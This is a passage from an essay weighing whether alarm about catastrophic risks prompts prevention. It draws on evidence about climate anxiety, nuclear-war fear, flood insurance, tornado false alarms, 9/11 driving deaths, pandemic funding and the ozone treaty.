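Worry can also become severe enough to stop people functioning. In *Development and validation of a measure of climate change anxiety* (2020), Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia devised a questionnaire to detect this, with questions such as whether thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep or concentrate, or interferes with work or time with friends. Someone can be very worried about the climate and answer no to all of these. In their American samples, people with higher scores did not report noticeably more climate-friendly behaviour.

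The belief Pinker fears, that humanity is doomed, may be fairly common among the young. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman et al., 2021) reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. This is better evidence than the 2013 survey that many people hold this belief, but the study did not measure whether those who held it did less about climate change.

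Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries for *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*. People with more negative feelings about climate change had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They also reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 countries, but more environmental activism in only 12.

The gap between 24 and 12 matters for existential risk. A person can cycle to work or turn down the heating without asking anybody, and she can see that she has done it. Activism takes other people, and in some countries it can end in arrest. If worry reliably leads people to use less energy themselves but only sometimes to press for political change, it will help more with dangers that millions of small choices can reduce than with those that need a treaty.

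*Climate change anxiety* (Kühner et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with about 170,000 participants in 27 countries, linked climate anxiety both to lower wellbeing and to more climate-friendly behaviour and policy support. On average, anxious people don't appear to be paralysed. But "anxiety" means different things in different studies. Some use a questionnaire like Clayton and Karazsia's, while others use only questions about how anxious or worried people feel. Averaging their results could hide a group of people who do less because their anxiety is disabling, since they would be far outnumbered by people with milder feelings who do more.

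The link with lower wellbeing also complicates Dalio's claim that worry is protection, because the worrier may suffer for protection that everybody shares. The household in his example worries for an afternoon, buys tinned food and feels better, whereas somebody worried about the climate can do all that one person can and still have the same reason to worry.

### Fear of nuclear war in the 1980s

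During the last decade of the Cold War, psychologists studied worry about nuclear war, a danger closer to extinction. This worry rose sharply at the start of the 1980s. In Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high school seniors, the share who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from under a tenth in the mid-1970s to roughly three in ten by 1982.

The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research on adults in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). The typical American in these studies thought that nuclear war was fairly unlikely, did not expect to survive one, and said he seldom worried about it. He favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, as large majorities did in the polls of the time, but did nothing to bring one about.

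This could be complacency, since he thought war unlikely and rarely worried. It could also be paralysis, since he thought a war would kill him and he couldn't influence it. Or it could be neither, because even a worried citizen gains little by acting alone, as in the example of the ten countries.

The minority who campaigned against nuclear weapons worried more often than other people did. Fiske found that they were also more likely to believe that citizens could influence government policy on the weapons. This fits Witte's account of fear appeals, in which people respond usefully to a threat when they think they have a remedy. But campaigning may itself have created some of this confidence, since people who have stood in a crowd of several hundred thousand may find it easier to believe that governments will listen.

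Some people who worried about nuclear war campaigned against it, while others prepared to live through it. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983), in *The Threat of Nuclear War*, compared these activists and survivalists. They linked activism to the belief that people could prevent a war, and survivalism to the belief that people could survive one. The survivalists acted much like Dalio's household, but stocking a shelter does not make a war less likely. Surveys that measure only whether worried people "take action" would count both groups as successes.

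The worry did not last. *International Reactions to the Threat of Nuclear War* (1992), by Robert Schatz and Fiske, follows polls from several countries through what its subtitle calls "the rise and fall of concern in the eighties". People had good reason to feel safer, because relations between the superpowers improved in the second half of the decade. But the two sides still had tens of thousands of warheads between them when the decade ended, so the danger, though reduced, was not small.

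### Measuring worry before the action

Nearly all of these surveys measured worry and action at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which came first. Suppose, for example, that a woman who has worried about breast cancer for months has a mammogram, gets a clear result and feels relieved. If a researcher calls the next day, she will say that she isn't worried and has just been screened. A survey of many such women could suggest that worry discourages screening, even though worry led all of them to get screened.

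Surveys can also overstate how much worry leads people to act. A woman whose mammogram shows something suspicious will be more worried afterwards than before, so someone who surveys her later might mistake the worry her screening caused for the reason she got screened.

Jennifer Hay, Kevin McCaul and Renee Magnan (2006) avoided this problem in *Does worry about breast cancer predict screening behaviors?* by pooling only prospective studies, in which researchers measure worry first and then wait to see who gets screened. Across twelve studies with 3,342 women, those who worried more at the start were somewhat more likely to later examine their own breasts or have a mammogram, with a correlation of 0.12.

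That is a small effect. If half of all women get screened, a correlation of 0.12 means that about 56% of the more worried half do, compared with 44% of the less worried half. It is still evidence against the idea that worry about cancer generally keeps women from getting screened. But we can't learn much from this average about the few women who are terrified, and they are the most likely to resemble the man with the lump.

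Measuring worry before behavior does not rule out every other explanation for a link between them. A woman whose mother had breast cancer is likely to worry more, and her doctor is also more likely to send her for a mammogram. She might have gone just as promptly if she had never worried.

A mammogram, like a vaccination, is also an established precaution that a woman can take without waiting for anyone else to act. If worry raises screening only this much under such good conditions, worry alone probably wouldn't do much better at getting people to campaign for a treaty.

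### Does one worry push out another?

Pinker's claim that humanity has a finite budget of anxiety resembles a hypothesis from psychology, Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry." Weber proposed it in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), an article about why global warming did not frighten people more. The hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. Weber pointed to farmers in Argentina whose worry about the climate fell as their worry about politics grew, although the climate had become no safer.

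American opinion after the 2008 financial crisis seemed to follow the same pattern. Smith and Leiserowitz report that the share of Americans who called global warming a very serious problem fell from 44% in 2008 to 35% in 2009. Concern about the economy may have displaced concern about global warming, but they also list two other possible explanations, that people had grown tired of the issue and that the media were covering it less.

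The 2013 survey suggests the opposite. Randle and Eckersley asked people how concerned they were about 23 global issues, such as terrorism and fresh water, and 19 personal ones, such as retirement and loneliness. People who worried more about global issues also tended to worry more about personal ones, with a correlation of 0.49. If one kind of concern used up the capacity for the other, they should have worried less.

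That doesn't refute Weber, because some people may have a bigger pool than others. Rich families spend more than poor ones on both food and holidays, but each family still has a budget, and a more expensive holiday leaves it with less for food. To test the hypothesis, researchers need to follow the same people as a new threat appears.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test whether a new worry reduces concern about climate change. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the first wave had just killed tens of thousands there. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated it as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

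This is strong evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, since few new worries could be more absorbing than a pandemic. But with only two surveys, other events could have hidden an effect. Large, widely publicized climate protests took place in London in spring 2019. If they raised concern about the climate after the first survey, the pandemic might have lowered it again before the second.

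*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes worry from attention, which Weber's phrase combines. Worry is how uneasy people feel when they think about a danger, and attention is how much they think, read and talk about it. During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall in the same way. If anything, people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too.

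A man might spend all of March 2020 reading about hospitals and never think about climate change. If someone asked him how worried he was about it, he would remember that he was very worried and say so. But he would not have written to anyone about emissions that month, or noticed that his government had postponed a climate bill.

These results agree with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about AI causing extinction did not lower people's ratings of its present harms. They undermine Pinker's claim that anxiety is finite, but a new danger can still take news coverage or parliamentary time from an old one without making anyone less worried about the old one.

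Questions that force people to choose show this competition more clearly than questions about worry. In the polls that Smith and Leiserowitz cite, the share of Americans who wanted global warming to be a top priority for the president and Congress fell from 38% in 2007 to 25% in 2012. Yet from 2010 onwards, about three quarters still supported regulating carbon dioxide and funding research into renewable energy. Many people had evidently given climate change a lower priority without changing their minds about what to do. A politician planning her first year in office is likely to care more about voters' priorities than about which policies they support.

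### What the worried and the active have in common

People can also worry about a danger because they like the remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that American Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of global warming when the proposed solution relied on the free market than when it relied on government regulation. Some of the link between worry and policy support in Smith and Leiserowitz's survey probably arose in the same way, with people's politics shaping their view of the danger. Unlike people who already wanted more solar power and less oil, those who hated regulation had a motive not to worry about the climate.

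Action can also change worry. A volunteer for a disarmament group hears about missiles at every meeting and may end up much more frightened than when she joined. Another person gives £50 to the same group, feels that he has done his share and stops thinking about missiles. In a survey, people like the volunteer make worry appear to prompt more action than it does, while people like the donor make it appear to prompt less. Nobody can tell from a single survey which kind of person is more common.

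Friends, schooling and news habits may produce both the worry and the action. A student whose friends are all environmentalists will probably hear more about rising seas and get more invitations to demonstrations. She might go mainly for the company. Regression can adjust for such influences only if the researchers measured them, and it is hard to measure what a person's friends talk about.

Most of these studies also rely on people's own reports of what they do. Christine Kormos and Robert Gifford (2014), in *The validity of self-report measures of proenvironmental behavior*, pooled studies that compared people's reports of their environmental behaviour with an objective measure, such as a meter reading. The correlation was 0.46, so the reports accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in what people did. Random mistakes in memory would make worry look less useful than it is. But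 a person who has just told an interviewer that she is very worried about the climate may be embarrassed to report all her flights, and leaving some out would make it seem that worry had reduced her flying.

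## How people and governments act after disasters, false alarms and near misses

Records of purchases, journeys and deaths can correct what people say about themselves, although they show only what people did and not why.

Disasters, false alarms and near misses are most useful as evidence when chance has sorted people into groups, roughly as a researcher would. Suppose a storm floods one valley but not the next, where the houses and the risk are much the same. If people in the first valley then buy more insurance than people in the second, the flood is probably the reason. This is a natural experiment, and its conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that the two valleys were alike before the storm.

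### Nine years of flood insurance

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) used American floods to measure how long people stay careful after a disaster. Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so owners who want cover must buy a separate policy under a federal programme and renew it every year. Gallagher matched the programme's records with 643 floods that the president declared disasters between 1990 and 2007. He assumed that the year a flood hits a town is random after accounting for the town's geography and trends in its state.

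In the year of a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose 8% from the year before. The increase reached 9% the following year and then shrank steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When another flood hit the same town, the same rise and decline followed. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers 153 counties in Georgia over three decades, also describes a rise that quickly fades.

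A 9% rise is modest, equal to 18 more policies in a town with 200. The rise is also odd, because the flood gave owners little new reason to buy insurance. They could already consult detailed flood maps and decades of records, and the price of a policy hardly changed after a flood. Less costly floods prompted as much buying as costlier ones.

Fear may not explain the whole rise in flood insurance. Many people who accept federal disaster aid must buy it, and the economist Carolyn Kousky found in 2017 that this rule explained part of the increase after hurricanes. But Gallagher also looked at towns that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Their residents had no flood damage to claim for, yet they increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded towns did, and the effect lasted six years. They had probably seen the flood on the local news. They reacted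 just as strongly when the flooded town's flood history was very different from their own, so the news seems to have frightened people largely regardless of whether it was relevant to them.

Insurance coverage may decline because people forget the flood, or because they move away and sell to newcomers who never experienced it. Coverage fell faster in towns with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers contribute to the decline, but counties where more people moved in did not differ significantly from the rest.

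A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has only about a 9% chance of another flood within nine years, so an owner who buys a policy after one flood and lets it lapse nine years later will probably be uninsured for the next. In Dalio's terms, her worry led to useful action, but she didn't keep it up for as long as the danger lasted.

### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. Forecasters have long feared a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have sheltered for nothing stop sheltering. If this effect exists, it matters for Pinker's argument, because each mistaken warning of catastrophe would make people more complacent about the next.

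*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used records from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms. It compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, and controlled for other differences between tornadoes. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

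Casualty records don't show whether people ignored a warning, though, and places with many false alarms may also have flimsier houses or storms that are harder to see coming. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The figures imply that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

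Yet most of these people underestimated how often their warnings were false alarms. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although the true false alarm ratio in most places was over 50%. People's ratings did not predict what they did, but their county's actual ratio did. It is hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could reduce their trust. They may have absorbed the experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues advise significant caution about the result and note that most earlier research on hazards had found no cry-wolf effect.

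A larger study of the American Southeast also found no cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents and matched their answers with official warning records. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. About 30% of participants lived in counties where no warning in five years had matched an observed tornado in place and time. The survey relied on people's memories of what they had done, a weakness that casualty records don't share, but those records don't measure behaviour directly.

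In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that season. As Dillon-Merrill recounts, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the wasted evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

Repeated false alarms from the emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, seem to have had an effect closer to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. One resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would panic for a moment and then wait to find out whether it was real. She may well do that, but her siren goes off by mistake, and many people judge a faulty machine more harshly than a forecaster who had good reason to be worried. Her answer is also a prediction about her own behavior, and such predictions often prove wrong when compared with records of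 what people did.

*Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS evacuation alerts* tracks 580,000 devices during the wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. The first text message set off an immediate evacuation, and later ones had less effect. People may have tired of the messages, but many of those most willing to leave had presumably already left, and that effect is easy to mistake for alarm fatigue.

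A few false alarms from a trusted source seem to do little harm, but a persistently high rate may do some. Forecasters can avoid false alarms by waiting for firmer evidence, but then some tornadoes will arrive with little or no warning. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting shorter lead times to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

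### Lucky escapes

Hurricane Bertha's turn north was both a false alarm and a near miss for South Carolina. People who see it as a false alarm may conclude that the forecasters were wrong, while people who see it as a near miss may conclude that the forecasters were right about the danger and the state was lucky.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. They found that information about earlier near misses made the next hurricane seem less risky to people, so they were less inclined to take precautions. According to Newswise, professional risk experts relaxed in the same way as the public.

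The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. A family that stayed home safely through three hurricanes may decide to stay for a fourth if they remember only that the house was fine. If they also remember that a tree crushed the car next door and could as easily have come through their own roof, they have a reason to leave. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied this difference using decisions about a household facing a hurricane and a Caribbean cruise, among others. People who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur made riskier choices. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, they "illegitimately underestimate the danger". People who saw near misses as disasters that almost occurred were more careful.

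As with the dam that held without repairs, it is reasonable to worry slightly less, but it is a mistake to treat three lucky outcomes as proof that the house is strong. These experiments mostly asked people to choose on paper, however, and the evacuations of 1996 suggest that people may take a real storm more seriously than an imagined one.

In the dispute between Dalio and Pinker, it matters that the same event can make people complacent or careful, depending on how they describe it afterwards. A government's report that "the system worked" after a close call may be true and still encourage complacency.

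### The people who drove instead

In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Passenger miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier and 12% lower in December. Some of those people drove instead, which is far more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as one non-stop flight. By that estimate, someone who drove 600 miles to avoid a non-stop flight took about fifty times the risk.

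*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimates that 1,595 more people than expected died in US road crashes in the year after the September 11 attacks, about six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. The baseline was the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000, adjusted slightly upward for the higher numbers of early 2001. Every month from October 2001 to September 2002 was above it, by a total of 1,505 fatal crashes, with an average of 1.06 deaths per crash. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which had been growing by 1% a year, was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier. Both traffic and crashes returned to normal after about twelve months.

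Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimated that there were 344 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in all. They used regression to control for time trends, weather and road conditions. Their estimate changed as the work went on. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) had reported 1,200, and another version of the work allows for as many as 2,300.

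A third estimate covers only the first three months after 9/11. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected the earlier trends of 2000 and 2001 forward and found 1,018 more road deaths than expected, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004).

| | Compared with | Extra deaths, last three months of 2001 | Extra deaths in all |
|---|---|---|---|
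| Gigerenzer | Five-year average | About 336 | 1,595 |
| University of Michigan | Projected trend | 1,018 | No estimate |
| Blalock and colleagues | Regression with controls | About 1,032 | About 2,170 |

For the same three months, the first estimate is about a third as large as either of the other two. Most of the gap must come from different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway, which no record can show.

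Sivak and Flannagan also doubt that people just swapped planes for cars. Almost half of the increase in deaths was on local roads, which are not the main routes for trips people would otherwise fly. On rural interstates, traffic rose by 4% more than expected and deaths by only 1%. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the deaths. Some drivers may have been tense or distracted, or families may have taken holidays closer to home. Garrick Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun that the new security checks also put some travellers off flying. People who drove to avoid a queue were not acting out of worry, although other people's worry may have led to the queue.

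People in Spain reacted differently. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and that decades of terrorism had made one more attack less of a shock. Ayton, Murray and Hampton found in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (2019) that people in London used the Underground less after the July 2005 bombings and that bicycle accidents rose.

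These cases are the best evidence in this section for Pinker's view that alarm can kill. The danger was real, but worry led people to do something that was almost certainly worse than doing nothing. Avoiding a flight in October 2001 was not absurd, because nobody could be sure the hijackings were over, but people compared flying with staying safe, when for many of them the real alternative was a long drive. Much of the harm depended on the alternatives available, and frightened Spaniards, who had fewer cars, seem to have come to less harm.

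### Ebola, COVID-19 and the money afterwards

Governments can also lose interest after a disaster has passed. In September 2019, about three months before COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board complained in its report *A World at Risk* that the world had allowed "a cycle of panic and neglect" over pandemics. The board is an independent group set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank.

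The cycle of alarm and neglect was clear after Ebola, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. In December 2014 the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding, part of it to help poorer countries detect outbreaks early. By the start of 2018 that money was running out, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prepared to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress found some replacement money, which prevented the deepest cuts. In spring 2018 the White House broke up the National Security Council team responsible for pandemics. The World Bank had created an insurance scheme to release money quickly in an outbreak, but it didn't pay out its $196 million for COVID-19 until April 2020, when the virus was almost everywhere. The Bank closed the scheme a year later.

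But Ebola had more lasting effects than the floods in the towns Gallagher studied. WHO gained a permanent emergencies programme. In 2017, a group of governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines that companies had little reason to develop. CEPI soon funded Oxford research on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and the researchers used the same technology for their COVID-19 vaccine in 2020.

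Governments and donors began to neglect pandemic preparedness while people were still dying of COVID-19, even though it had killed far more people than Ebola, including in the richest countries. In March 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. The same month, CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion and raised about $1.5 billion. WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to be properly prepared. A new Pandemic Fund opened that September to help them. By early 2025 it had awarded about $885 million, roughly one month of the estimated need.

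The largest commitment of the period is the WHO pandemic agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. Under it, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. In return they would get access to samples and genetic data from dangerous germs. The negotiators left the details of this exchange to an annex, which the Assembly wanted by May 2026, and no country could sign the agreement before the annex was ready. The agreement then needs sixty ratifications to take effect, and a year after its adoption it still bound no country. More modest changes to the existing International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them.

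Meanwhile, funding was falling. The United States, long WHO's largest funder, formally left in January 2026. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in *Financing Global Health 2025* that international aid for health fell by 21% in one year, to $39 billion, about half of its 2021 peak. These figures cover all health aid, of which pandemic preparedness is a small part.

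Some of the decline came from anger about the last emergency rather than from neglect. The Trump administration gave WHO's handling of COVID-19 as a reason for leaving the organization, and its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for years. A model in which worry only fades, like the invented society with its 10% danger, doesn't account for people turning against prevention after a fright.

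Britain's aid cuts fit Pinker's argument better. In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for more defence spending. A finance ministry has a finite budget, whether or not people's worry is finite, so ministers who fear Russia could move money from disease control to defence without becoming less afraid of disease.

### What outlasts the fright

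Some precautions survive long after most people have stopped thinking about the danger, because laws or dedicated taxes keep them in place. Dutch water boards, a few of which date from the Middle Ages, raise their own taxes for dykes and drainage, so they do not have to persuade parliament of the danger every year to get funding. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws to allow emergency approval of diagnostic tests. Those laws were still in force in February 2020, when it approved its first COVID-19 test within weeks of its first case.

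The influenza laboratories that WHO coordinates have shared samples since 1952. Flu returns every winter and manufacturers need to know which strains to put in the vaccine, so the laboratories have regular work, unlike other parts of pandemic planning. This work keeps staff and equipment in place for when a dangerous strain appears.

Gallagher discusses a smaller version of the same idea: selling flood insurance in contracts that last several years or renew automatically, so that owners who buy out of fear stay covered unless they take steps to cancel. He adds that some frightened owners may buy more cover than they need, since most policies cost 30–40% more than the expected damage. Any measure designed to outlast worry has this drawback, because it preserves bad decisions as well as good ones, and airport queues have also persisted since 2001.

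These are hand-picked successes, and governments have also created agencies after disasters only to abolish them in later budgets. In each success, people either made a single decision to keep the work going, while they were still paying attention, or tied it to something that had to be done every year anyway.

### When there is no second time

People cannot learn from an extinction as they do from a flood, and warnings of one face an unusual version of the cry-wolf problem. Survivors will always find that every past warning of imminent extinction was a false alarm, whether the danger was imaginary or they were very lucky. It is somewhat encouraging that many residents of the American Southeast kept heeding tornado warnings in counties where none had come true for years. But they had seen what tornadoes did elsewhere, they trusted the forecasters, and going to the basement took a few minutes.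 People warned about extinction have none of those advantages, and the precautions may cost billions.

People can learn about unprecedented dangers only from near misses, smaller disasters and disasters in other places, and they do respond to these. Towns that stayed dry bought insurance after seeing their neighbours flooded, though only a third as much as the flooded towns did, and without checking whether their neighbours' risk resembled their own. These responses are a poor guide to which unprecedented dangers deserve attention, but they suggest that governments are likely to act on one in the few years after something related has frightened them. South Korea used that period after a small outbreak to write a law it would need for a larger one.

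## Historical cases in which alarm was followed by prevention

Four cases come up often in arguments about existential risk: the ozone layer, the Y2K computer bug, nuclear weapons and asteroids. In each, somebody raised an alarm, people with power acted, and the catastrophe did not happen. Dalio would predict this sequence, but it would look the same if the danger had been slight, or if governments and companies had acted for their own reasons. To tell the difference, one has to know how the warning reached the people who made the decisions, what other pressures they faced, and what they would probably have done without it.

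### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in most spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they are safe in a kitchen but also last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and releases their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because each round of reactions leaves it free to start another. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, and more people get skin cancer.

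Molina and Rowland held a press conference and called for an end to CFCs in spray cans, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Americans began buying fewer aerosols before any law restricted them. By 1978, according to Capital Chemist, a newsletter for chemists in Washington, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans, though not in refrigerators. Manufacturers argued that the science was too uncertain to justify even this partial ban.

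Public fear seems to have helped a lot in this first stage, but the remedy was very easy. Shoppers could buy roll-on deodorant instead of spray, and manufacturers could switch to butane, which was cheaper than CFCs. Refrigerators had no such substitute, and after the ban people largely stopped worrying. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, and within a few years world production was rising again.

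In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station was thinning sharply every spring. The lowest satellite reading had fallen from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

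DuPont took longer to persuade. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes DuPont representatives telling Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis. In March 1988 the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, was still writing to senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

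### Fear, profit and an old law

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. doubts that public worry had much to do with the treaty. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, he cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern, although the United States had signed the treaty a few months before. In an earlier post, Pielke (2012) argues that the invention of substitutes changed the politics and made effective action possible.

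Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's money in the air* adds a commercial motive. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international limit would create a market for newer chemicals that only DuPont and a few other companies were ready to supply. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) notes that the treaty is a standard example of business influence, since DuPont and its British rival ICI helped shape what governments asked for. If profit were the only reason for the treaty, the ozone layer would be a poor example for Dalio, because worry would not have led to the prevention.

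But Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the political impact of the ozone hole and to the threat of regulation at home, which dated from the earlier alarm. In 1977, with spray cans still in the news, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency in 1984 for failing to do so and won a timetable for a decision. American CFC makers then faced the prospect of strict rules that their foreign competitors would escape, and in 1986 they came out in favour of an international limit. DuPont said that year that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created demand for them.

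The poll shows that few people were very worried when the treaty was signed, but it doesn't show that worry didn't matter. People had been worried ten years earlier, and a law kept working after their worry had faded.

The United States also had a selfish reason to act. The economist Scott Barrett used the EPA's figures to compare the country's costs and benefits. Cutting CFCs would cost it about $21 billion. Americans would gain about $3.6 trillion if every country joined in, mostly from cancers avoided over more than a century, and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. The country was thus like a government in the ten-country example that values its own share of the benefit at far more than its payment. Poorer countries had less to gain, so the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 helped those that joined to pay for the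 change.

Another way to judge the warning's effect is to imagine the same world without it. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 two thirds of the ozone was gone, and a fair-skinned person in Washington would burn in about five minutes. The simulation shows how serious the danger was, but it is an unlikely account of a world without the warning because it assumes eight decades in which nobody responds to the damage. More likely, countries would have agreed on a treaty later. Without Molina and Rowland, scientists would still have found the ozone hole in 1985, but they would have had to start working out its cause then, and there would have been no earlier ban on aerosols and no law ready for the EPA to enforce. The warning probably brought action forward by several years, which mattered because each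 year's CFC production would stay in the air for decades.

Some observers think governments still acted too late. *Global environmental politics*, a review of the negotiations, contrasts observers who see a triumph of cooperation with others who think commercial interests caused delays and perhaps irreversible damage.

### How the ozone layer is doing now

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) summarises the official 2022 assessment, which projected that the layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In November 2026, NASA projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would recover in the 2070s. The full text of the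 next official assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributes the growth to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

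The treaty has also kept working without much public attention, partly because scientists keep measuring the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell quickly. Companies may still legally make ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, and more of these chemicals escape than the treaty's negotiators assumed. *Continuing industrial emissions* (2026), a study in *Nature Communications*, estimates that if about 3.6% keeps escaping instead of 0.5%, recovery outside the polar regions could take about seven years longer. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the treaty's fund over three years, about half of it left over from earlier funding. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

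### What the Y2K programmers fixed

Pinker calls the ozone hole a global challenge that the world has dealt with. He considers the Y2K bug the opposite extreme, a panic about very little.

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. A program that worked out a customer's age in 1999 subtracted 65 from 99 and got 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. A program that checked expiry dates might read 00 as 1900 and treat a valid card as expired. Depending on the program, such an error might make it print nonsense, reject a payment or stop.

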